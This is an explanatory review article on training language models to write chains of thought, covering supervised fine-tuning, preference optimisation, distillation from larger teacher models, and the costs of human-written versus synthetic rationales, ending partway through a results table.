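# Fine-tuning language models for chain-of-thought reasoning: data costs, ambiguous steps and preference optimisation

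## Chains of thought and how models are trained to write them

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. It writes by choosing one token at a time. A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Chains help most on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic puzzles. A model can be asked for a chain in the prompt or trained to write one without being asked.

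The usual example is a school problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the model must say how many he has now. The model can answer "11" directly, or it can first write a chain of thought: "Roger started with 5. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." With the chain, the 6 is already in the text when the model does the addition, and the model has used a few dozen tokens' worth of computation on the problem instead of one or two.

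### Asking for a chain

The tennis ball example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used few-shot prompting and no training. Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before a new question so that the model continues the pattern. Each example is normally a question with a bare answer, but Wei and colleagues put a chain of thought between the two. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. In their illustration, the question after Roger's is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example had a bare answer, but when the example included a chain, it worked out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

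On GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step maths word problems, the change raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gain. When the model wrote only dots before answering, one for each character in the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no chain, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Putting the chain after the answer did no better, so the steps have to come first. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps, such as Roger's (5 + 2 × 3), but it helped little on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is turning the question into an equation.

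Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples, an approach known as zero-shot chain of thought. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model write a chain. Then they gave the model the question and chain again with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the final answer. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another arithmetic set, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples with chains still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly worse than no added phrase. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the step-by-step instruction slightly lowered accuracy.

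A single sentence can have such a large effect most likely because the model already had the ability to reason. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) survey this literature in *Igniting Language Intelligence* and cite experiments in which models kept about 80 to 90% of their performance when the steps in the worked examples were invalid. They conclude that a prompt makes a model reason but does not teach it how. If so, prompting would do little for a model that learned too little about reasoning in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text.

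The smaller models of 2022 and 2023 were in that position. Wei and colleagues' figures for GSM8K, in per cent correct, show it clearly:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
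| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Most models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) performed worse when asked for a chain. Wei and colleagues describe the small models' chains as fluent but illogical. These models were already weak at arithmetic. They failed even to apply the pattern of a worked example to new symbols, and they often repeated themselves or wandered without reaching a final answer that a program could extract.

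The exact threshold is less clear. Wei and colleagues put it at around 100 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues put it at 20 billion, based on UL2, but UL2 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and no more than about 3 on the other arithmetic sets. Some small models did not produce a chain at all. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, found that Flan-T5, an open Google model, often ignored the step-by-step instruction, so they forced it to write at least eight tokens before answering. The 11-billion-parameter version then scored 38.6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 41.0% when it answered directly. To fix this, they trained it on rationales, short written explanations that lead to an answer.

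### Training on chains

Training models to write chains of thought is older than prompting them to do so. Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues with training a model on natural-language rationales for maths problems in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues with doing the same to a pretrained model in 2021. The method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given target texts, token by token. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given Roger's problem, it might well write another problem about tennis balls instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes SFT as showing the model instructions paired with good responses and training it to imitate them.

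For reasoning, each training example has a question x, a rationale r and an answer a. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October, join the last two into one target text, y = [r; a], and give the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a single example it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad y = [r; a]$$

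θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(y_t | y_{<t}, x) is the probability the model assigns to the t-th token of the target text, given the question and all earlier target tokens. The negative logarithm of this probability acts as a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability nears 0. The formula adds these penalties over the whole text, and training averages the totals over all the examples.

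In the target chain for Roger's problem, the token after "2 cans of 3 make" is "6". If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9, this token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives "6" a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6, and the training step changes the parameters to make "6" more likely there. Fine-tuning changes θ, whereas prompting changes only x, which is why a fine-tuned model can write a chain with no examples in its prompt.

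Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, the loss splits into two parts, −log π(r | x) for the chain and −log π(a | x, r) for the answer given the chain. Every token has equal weight, so in Roger's case the chain contributes a few dozen terms to the loss and the answer perhaps one or two. The imbalance is much larger when chains run to thousands of tokens. Yu and colleagues describe one method that computes the loss on the answer tokens alone, to keep long chains from outweighing the answer.

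Nothing in the formula refers to arithmetic. If the training chain had contained the mistake "2 cans of 3 make 5", the same loss would push the model towards "5" just as hard. If the model favoured an equally good chain with different wording (3 and 3 is 6, and 5 more is 11), the loss would penalise it for departing from the text. The loss measures how closely the model imitates the text, not whether the text is true or logical, so any correctness the model learns has to come from the examples. Yu and colleagues are more hopeful, and write that training on long chains compels a model to internalise causal structure instead of surface correlations. That may often happen, since working out the product may be the easiest way to predict "6" across thousands of different problems. But a model that predicted the tokens equally well in some shallower way would have the same loss.

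A second weakness is exposure bias, which Yu and colleagues list. During SFT the model always predicts the next token from the target text, but in use it predicts from its own text. If it makes an early mistake, it has to continue a kind of chain it never saw in training, with no practice at recovering. They also list overfitting and limited generalisation among the drawbacks of plain imitation.

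Besides text to copy, models can be trained on preference pairs or verifiable rewards. A preference pair is two chains or steps for the same problem, with one marked as better. For example, the chain that ends in 11 could be preferred to one that adds 5 + 2 + 3 and ends in 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common way of using such pairs, trains the model to favour the better one without first building a separate scoring model. A verifiable reward is computed by a program, such as 1 if the final number matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Checking only the answer can reward a bad chain. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from the largest LaMDA model that ended in the right answer, they found that two had reached it by coincidence.

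This leaves three questions open. The first is who writes the chains and how much that costs. Wei and colleagues thought the effort trivial for eight examples in a prompt but possibly prohibitive for fine-tuning. The second is whether learning from comparisons adds anything to imitation. A pair shows what a plausible mistake looks like, which a single good chain does not, but a person or a program has to produce the worse chain and mark it. The third is whether natural language is a good medium for the steps. "2 cans of 3" leaves the reader to work out 3 of what, while a line of code has to specify it. However, bare equations did little to improve results on GSM8K, which is evidence in favour of natural language.

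### The order of training in late 2026

Developers now build what they call reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, in which the model checks its work and changes its approach. The usual training order is pretraining, then SFT on such traces, then sometimes preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* gives this sequence, including the preference stage.

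Recent papers differ on how standard that middle stage is. *WildTrace* (October 2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern recipe. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also lists three, but with on-policy distillation in place of DPO. In this method, the student (the model in training) writes its own chains and a teacher model supplies a training signal at every token. The student still learns by imitation, but it trains on its own text, which directly addresses exposure bias.

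Part of the disagreement is between leading laboratories and everyone else. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, recorded in June 2026, the researchers Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers reviewed the recipes published since 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2 in November 2024, ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on reinforcement learning. It used SFT mainly as a "cold start", to get the model to write usable traces that reinforcement learning could then improve. Timbers notes that the leading recipes stopped using DPO from about that point, though Ai2 kept it for OLMo 3 in late 2025. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most when a model has learned from other models' outputs and still has flaws to fix, and that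 laboratories with a more refined process need it less. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part, and that nobody has run the full set of comparisons that would settle the question.

Smaller developers differ on whether to use DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November technical report on a model of about a billion parameters, describes a long stage of distillation from a teacher and a short DPO run, followed by reinforcement learning interleaved with brief rounds of SFT on traces of up to 131,000 tokens. In 2022, a model that size could do nothing useful with a chain of thought, so the old size threshold evidently depended on prompting and the pretraining of the time. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed directly by reinforcement learning. It justifies verifiable rewards on the grounds that a program can check every prompt in the training set, so there is no need for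 a learned reward model whose noise could swamp the signal. That is a good argument against reward models, but a weaker one against DPO, which doesn't need a learned reward model either.

The order of the training stages affects the result. Acikgoz and colleagues varied the training that a 4-billion-parameter student received before on-policy distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Distillation reached 35.4% accuracy when it followed a brief round of SFT on the teacher's correct chains, compared with 33.6% without SFT. The benefit of SFT levelled off after roughly 75 to 150 training steps. Reinforcement learning first produced a much stronger student, at 38.5%, but the same distillation then lowered its accuracy to 28.4%. These results come from one pair of models from one family, tested mostly on mathematics, and other pairs may behave differently.

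The newest approach in the Interconnects review is to train several specialist models, in mathematics or coding for example, and merge them into one student by on-policy distillation. Each specialist still normally starts with SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, but used it to seed reasoning behaviour for R1 rather than as a separate product. All the 2026 recipes in the review include SFT at some stage, so they all need written chains.

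## Reasoning steps written by people and what they cost

People wrote the earliest reasoning chains used for training. GSM8K, the set of school maths problems on which Wei and colleagues tested their prompts, also includes human-written solutions for training. Its makers have described the work in more detail than most.

### How people wrote GSM8K

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the dataset in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 problems with solutions in plain English, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Their employer, OpenAI, hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand. It then hired Surge AI, a data-labelling company, which has published an account of the job along with OpenAI's instructions to the writers.

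The instructions are short. A solution should take two to eight steps, use arithmetic that a person can do without a calculator, and end in a whole number. Writers should show where each number comes from, for example by writing "Jason has 8/2=4 apples" rather than "Jason has 4 apples", and should not reuse a setting, such as a trip to the zoo.

Surge AI favoured people with degrees in maths, science or engineering, who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. An experienced worker reviewed each recruit's first five problems before the recruit could join. One recruit who failed had submitted a problem nearly identical to Roger's, in which Mom has 10 oranges and Aunt Mary gives her 3 bags of 2. The solution read "3\*2=6" and "10+6=16". The arithmetic is right, and Surge AI doesn't explain why the solution is faulty. The fault is probably that the steps are written without words to explain that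 6 is the number of oranges in the bags.

GPT-3 supplied starter questions, but they often made no sense, and most writers found it easier to start from scratch. Surge AI used a program to measure how similar the problems were and threw out near-duplicates, such as a question about soda and water that had the same structure as one about pens and pencils. Other workers then solved every problem again. If their answers differed from the original, the team fixed or dropped the problem. When workers repeated this check on a smaller subset, they still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Some disagreements came from the wording. In one problem, Nathan "adds an extra blanket" when he is cold, and one night he adds half of the 14 in his closet. Solvers could count 7 blankets or 8, depending on whether they thought the bed already had one.

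The check compares only final answers, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that more problems may contain subtle errors. Even so, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full written solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on the final answers alone.

### The other public datasets

According to Kim and colleagues, most early work on training with rationales relied on nine public datasets: QASC, AQuA, GSM8K, QED, StrategyQA, SenseMaking, CREAK, e-SNLI and ECQA. Only AQuA and GSM8K are about mathematics. The others mostly contain short justifications of answers about science, everyday life or the meaning of a sentence. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortage of such datasets to the difficulty of gathering rationales from people.

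These datasets differ widely in how their workers' writing was checked. AQuA, the oldest, is large and loosely checked. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (*Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, 2017) began with 34,202 multiple-choice algebra problems of the kind found in graduate admission tests. They showed crowdworkers five of these at a time and asked them to choose one and write a similar problem with its own rationale, which produced another 70,318 problems. The researchers read only a sample of each worker's output. Some workers changed little more than the numbers, and others copied problems from the web. Cobbe and colleagues call the result heavily templated, with poor quality control of the solutions. They also cite a finding that about 30% of MathQA, a later attempt to clean up part of AQuA, contains inconsistencies.

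For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues collected explanations for more than half a million pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They hired 6,325 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *e-SNLI* reports an average of 860 explanations per worker, which would make over five million. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the average as 86, which fits the size of the dataset.

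Workers first highlighted the words that decided the label, then had to use at least half of them in an explanation. The web page rejected text that was too short or that copied one of the sentences. Many workers still used formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", so Camburu and colleagues collected new explanations for the 11% of explanations that matched one. In a final sample of 1,000, they judged 9.62% to be wrong overall, and 19.55% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. A good explanation for those pairs has to cover several points, and workers had an incentive to write less.

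ECQA shows that closer supervision can produce better explanations. It covers 10,962 questions from CommonsenseQA, which already had crowdsourced explanations in an earlier dataset, CoS-E. For *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues hired a private firm with its own quality team and asked for reasons against the wrong options as well as for the right one. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E explanation was "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation adds that a frisbee can be in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA explanations average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 in CoS-E. Judges who compared the two on 100 questions preferred ECQA's in 92% of cases and CoS-E's in less than 1%. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, lists CoS-E's automatic checks as a minimum of four words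 and a ban on copying from the question or the answer options, which keep out empty text but easily let thin explanations through.

### What makes human rationales expensive

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) open *STaR*, which presents their method for having a model write its own rationales, by arguing that writing rationales by hand is expensive and that nobody can build a dataset of them for every interesting problem. They give no prices. Their argument groups together several expenses that vary in different ways: the time each item takes, the expertise it needs, the checking, and the need to start again for each new task.

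Writing a rationale for an ordinary problem takes a modest amount of time. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports paying crowdworkers $2.00 per question for rationales that should take seven to ten minutes to write. Such estimates can be badly wrong. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for which people marked the passages that support an answer, includes one task that paid $1.50 and took 21 minutes on average, or about $4.30 an hour, which the researchers had not intended.

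Expert annotators cost more per hour and take longer. In *ERASER*, general annotators earned $8.50 an hour and needed 5 minutes for a film review, which comes to about 70 cents per review. Medical professionals took 31 minutes for a research document and cost $13 per document, roughly 18 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the documents, as is normally the case with expert work. Both groups only marked text, and writing out the reasoning would presumably have taken longer.

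Checking explanations can cost as much as writing them. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) paid $0.30 each for most of the short explanations of causes and effects in *COPA-SSE*, and another $0.30 to have five people rate each one. With Amazon's fees and a second round of collection at higher pay, 9,747 explanations cost $8,651, or about $0.89 each. Only 44% scored at least 3.5 stars out of 5, so each good one cost about $2. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced a dataset of questions about film scenes. Each question, with its answer and rationale, cost $0.22, and detailed feedback on a submission of one to three questions cost $0.40.

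The part of the argument that depends most on how models learn is the claim that each new task needs a new dataset. That is true only if training on one task does little for the next, and Kim and colleagues found that training on rationales for many tasks also improved models on tasks outside the training set. A new dataset does require new instructions, writers and checks. Even to make 136 worked examples for their prompts, Kim and colleagues had two of their team write a rationale for each and a third choose between them.

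### What laboratories pay experts in 2026

The leading laboratories now pay professionals to do much of this work. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models. Most advertised rates are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks recruiting platforms' job boards. In the four weeks to 4 December, the median rate advertised for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Actual earnings may differ from advertised rates.

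凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who lost her content-marketing work to AI. An advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on her project were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took a few hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it soon afterwards.

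A program can test whether code runs but not whether advertising copy is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write lists of criteria for good answers, so that models can learn by trial and error in fields like advertising too. Some of the money spent on human writing therefore goes towards these marking criteria as well as the answers themselves.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for those six months. Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that held throughout the period, they earned an average of around $525 per week, equivalent to less than 12 hours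 at $45 an hour. Most of them must therefore work part-time or earn far less than the rates in the headlines. The payments to contractors also cover grading and evaluation, so the share spent on written reasoning is unknown.

### A worked budget

A rough budget for a dataset the size of GSM8K's training set shows how much the cost depends on who writes the reasoning steps. The budget uses the following assumptions.

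- **Size:** 7,500 problems.
- **Writing:** crowdworkers get the $2.00 per question of the 2023 reading-comprehension dataset. Professionals take two hours per problem, which is a guess based on the "few hours" at Mercor.
- **Checking:** two other people check every item. Crowdworkers get $0.30 per check, also the 2023 price, and professionals take half an hour each, another guess.
- **Rejection:** 11% of items fail and need writing and checking once more. This is the share that Camburu and colleagues had to replace.
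- **Left out:** recruitment, management and platform fees.

| | School maths, crowdworkers | Professional task at $45 an hour | Professional task at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, per item | $2.00 | $90 | $600 |
| Two checks | $0.60 | $45 | $300 |
| Redoing 11% | $0.29 | $14.85 | $99 |
| Total per item | $2.89 | $149.85 | $999 |
| 7,500 items | about $21,600 | about $1.12 million | about $7.5 million |

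The cost argument is weak for school maths, at least for a company. About $22,000 is trivial for OpenAI, though it is a serious sum for a university group. The argument gets stronger as datasets grow. Cobbe and colleagues guessed that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of the test problems by fine-tuning alone. At $2.89 per problem, that data would have cost over $2.1 million. The 1.84 million rationales that Kim and colleagues obtained from a larger model would have cost about $5.3 million if crowdworkers had written them. If professionals wrote the solutions, even a dataset the size of GSM8K would cost millions at the higher rate. The total depends more on the guess about hours than on anything else in the table.

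### When human rationales work no better

Paying people does not guarantee rationales that help a model. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested human-written rationales in few-shot prompts for PaLM. They wrote rationales for four to six examples per task, then replaced one rationale at a time with one that PaLM had generated and that ended in the right answer, without changing the examples. The replacements often gave higher accuracy than the human originals. On three of the four tasks, the human rationales did significantly worse than examples with no rationale. The three were e-SNLI, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and a test of whether a line from a film review is positive.

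Accuracy varied substantially with the rationales in the prompt, but the effect is hard to predict from reading them. For example, any checker would accept both rationales about the claim that some smiling children are frowning: the human one, "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time," and PaLM's, "Smiling and waving is not frowning."

These results come from prompting one old model on three tasks that hardly need intermediate steps. They don't conflict with the GSM8K results, where solving the problems depends on the steps and training on them roughly quadrupled accuracy. Still, they undermine the assumption that a rationale helps a model because one person wrote it and another approved it.

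### Human and synthetic data for the same money

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compares human preference pairs with synthetic ones, which models both write and judge, under a fixed budget. The two tasks were giving helpful answers in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Neither is a reasoning task, so the results apply to reasoning data only by analogy.

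The human price of about $1.30 per pair is an estimate based on a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, who spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for some 39,000 to 45,000 samples. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. For each pair, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote two responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared them 32 times, with the majority deciding which was better. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness pairs. At these prices, $1,000 buys about 769 human pairs or 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

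Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B, at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. For human data they added a budget of $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. They trained each model with SFT on the better responses and then with DPO on the pairs. Another model then compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate was the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

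At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The helpfulness experiments include no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossing point could be anywhere in that range. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after $300 of human summaries and recovered only after spending reached about $7,800.

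Mixing the two sources did not help much either. On a $13,000 budget for summarisation, Llama won between 52% and 56% of comparisons after training on a mixture, compared with 59% on human data alone and 72% in its best result with synthetic data. The choice of human dataset also mattered. Training on SHP, a popular dataset of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse.

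The model that judged the comparisons might have favoured text written by models. Banerjee and colleagues checked 50 comparisons per task and found that the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, although the annotators agreed on only 60% of the summary comparisons. The pattern also held when they varied the human price between $1.00 and $1.60.

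The price difference between human and synthetic data would probably be larger for reasoning data. A program can check Roger's 11 against the known answer for almost nothing, which would remove the need for judging, nearly all of the synthetic cost. Writing a careful solution also takes a person longer than picking the better of two responses. But cheap generation helps only if the generator can solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the early levelling-off to the quality of the synthetic data, which all came from one small model, rather than to the budget. An expert's solution is therefore worth the most on problems that the available models still get wrong.

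## Reasoning steps written by a larger model

A model that can solve a kind of problem can write training chains for it at a small fraction of what people charge. From late 2022, several research groups trained small models on chains written by OpenAI's largest models. Small models like these had mostly done worse in Wei and colleagues' tests when asked for a chain. Training a smaller "student" model on text from a larger "teacher" is a form of distillation.

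### One task at a time

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, call their method Fine-tune-CoT. The teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, receives each training question with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and writes a chain and an answer. A program then keeps only the chains whose answers match the known ones, a step known as answer filtering, and the student trains on these chains by ordinary SFT. For Roger's problem, a chain that ends in 11 would go into the training set and a chain that ends in 10 would not. People have to supply the questions and answers, but no rationales.

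Ho and colleagues tested students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on 12 tasks, training a separate student for each task. The largest student's results on MultiArith, one of the arithmetic sets that Kojima and colleagues used, show the effect best:

| Method | Accuracy on MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|
| Student, prompted to think step by step | 5.0 |
| Student, prompted with worked examples | 10.0 |
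| Student, trained on answers alone | 15.0 |
| Student, trained on one chain per problem | 33.3 |
| Student, trained on up to 64 chains per problem | 53.3 |
| Teacher, prompted to think step by step | 78.9 |

The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On GSM8K, the same student reached 6.8% after training on chains and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, training on answers alone worked far better, reaching 76.2% against 56.8% for chains. Many of the errors on arithmetic problems were calculation mistakes. One student was right to add 44 new walnut trees to the 33 already in a park, but got 83. Part of the MultiArith gain came from familiar wording, since many of the problems share templates. When Ho and colleagues split the data so that no template appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 13 points to 21.4%.

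Filtering chains by their final answer lets some bad reasoning through. Ho and colleagues read the teacher's chains for Date Understanding, a multiple-choice task, and found faulty reasoning in 28% of those with the right answer. Removing the faulty chains by hand cut the training set from 170 chains to 123, and the largest student's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.0%. Training on a random 123 of the original 170 gave 50.5%. The clean chains were better than a random sample of the same size, but the full set was better than both. The test had only 111 questions, so these gaps amount to five or six questions each. The three training sets ranked in the same order for the 1.3-billion-parameter student, with wider gaps.

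Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, trained even smaller students, versions of Meta's open model OPT with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The teacher was another version of GPT-3. They wrote about ten example chains per task for its prompt and had it write 30 chains for every training question. Their main finding is that the number of chains per question matters. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest student scored 60.2% after training on answers alone, 50.0% with one chain per question and 67.0% with 30. Using 50 chains brought no further improvement. Li and colleagues also tried keeping only five chains per question, chosen for their variety or for the probability the teacher gave them. Five chosen at random often did about as well, and no selection came close to the full 30. On CommonsenseQA, however, one chain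 per question did slightly better than 30.

Extra chains were cheap. Ho and colleagues paid $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for the teacher, so a chain of 128 tokens, their usual limit, cost about a quarter of a cent, excluding the question's tokens. They put the cost of having a person produce one more question and answer at $0.67, which would buy about 260 chains. Their whole project, including preliminary experiments, cost $1,981 in OpenAI fees.

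### Nine rationale datasets among 1,836 tasks

Both methods mainly produce specialists. A student trained on date problems can handle more date problems, but users usually want a small model that can reason about tasks it has not trained on. In one brief test of this ability, Li and colleagues trained a student on chains for three tasks, then gave it a few examples of a new task, judging whether film reviews were positive. It scored 79.6%, while a student trained without chains scored zero because it did not choose from the right set of labels.

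Google had already trained Flan-T5 on a wide range of tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data, which covers 1,836 language tasks phrased as instructions. Only nine of the datasets included rationales, and these were the nine public ones that researchers had relied on until then. Kim and colleagues count about 180,000 examples in these nine, just over 1% of the collection's 15 million, although Google's mixing weights may have given them a larger share of the training.

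This small share still had a large effect. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the rationale data and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had scored below human raters. Leaving out the rationales lowered accuracy with zero-shot chains from 33.9% to 18.2%. But when the prompt included worked examples, even the model trained with them scored higher with direct answers (39.3%) than with chains (35.2%).

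Studies disagree on whether chains of thought score higher than direct answers with zero-shot prompts. Longpre and colleagues report 26.2% for direct answers and 33.9% for chains. Kim and colleagues tested a Flan-T5 model of the same size and got 37.1% for direct answers and 34.1% for chains. The chain scores are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how the two groups scored direct answers. For tasks with fixed options, Kim and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so formatting errors could not lower its score.

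Kim and colleagues attribute the poor chains of small Flan models to training on only nine tasks with rationales and 1,827 without. This fits with how SFT works, since it trains a model to reproduce the text that follows a question, which in the Flan data was nearly always a bare answer. The nine datasets also cover few kinds of problem. None of them involves keeping track of objects as people swap them, for example, which is a BIG-Bench Hard task.

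### How Kim and colleagues built the CoT Collection

The CoT Collection adds rationales to Flan tasks that had only answers. Kim and colleagues chose 1,060 of the 1,836 tasks, counting each prompt template for a dataset as a separate task. They left out non-public datasets, duplicates and tasks whose inputs and outputs did not match. They also dropped tasks with long outputs, because a rationale and its answer had to fit into 512 tokens. They dropped sentiment analysis, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to and telling apart the senses of a word, because large models' rationales for these tasks were very short and uninformative in early trials.

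Writing example rationales for each of the 1,060 tasks would have taken too long, so Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by format into 26 groups, such as multiple-choice questions or dialogue. They gave each group a prompt with six to eight of the 136 worked examples that three of the authors had prepared by hand. Some groups share examples, which is presumably why 136 were enough. The examples vary in quality, and in one the rationale only repeats the answer.

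The teacher was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code as well as text. Its prompt contained the worked examples, followed by a new question and its correct answer, and Codex then wrote a rationale. For Roger's problem, the prompt would already contain the answer, "11". Kim and colleagues found that putting the answer before the rationale was crucial for good rationales, and they suggest that it means the teacher doesn't have to solve the problem. The student's training text uses the usual order, with the rationale before the answer.

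This changes what the teacher's text represents. If π_T is the teacher's probability distribution, x the question, r the rationale, a the known answer and â the teacher's own answer, the two ways of collecting data are

$$\text{Fine-tune-CoT:}\quad (r, \hat a) \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x), \ \text{kept if } \hat a = a$$

$$\text{CoT Collection:}\quad r \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, a)$$

Fine-tune-CoT trains only on chains that led the teacher to the right answer, though sometimes by luck. This excludes problems the teacher cannot solve, so the data is skewed towards easy ones. Showing the teacher the answer keeps hard problems in the data, but the rationale it writes may not lead to the answer by itself.

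Kim and colleagues generated five rationales per example and removed any that did not contain the correct answer, exceeded the length limit, duplicated an earlier rationale or repeated sentences. They also removed the program code that Codex often began to write after finishing a rationale. Checking for the correct answer caught some real failures, mostly in mathematics. When asked to explain why c = −28 solves 690c + 14,495 = −4,825, Codex made a mistake in the first subtraction and ended with c ≈ −14.02. But this check is weaker than answer filtering, because Codex can pass it by copying the answer from its prompt.

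This produced 1.84 million rationales. One training pass over them on eight A100 graphics processors took a day for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and a week for the 11-billion-parameter version. Kim and colleagues call the trained models CoT-T5.

### Results on unseen tasks

Kim and colleagues tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, split into 27 datasets, without worked examples in the prompt. The figures are in per cent correct:

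| Model | With a chain | Direct answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 34.06 | 37.14 | 35.60 |
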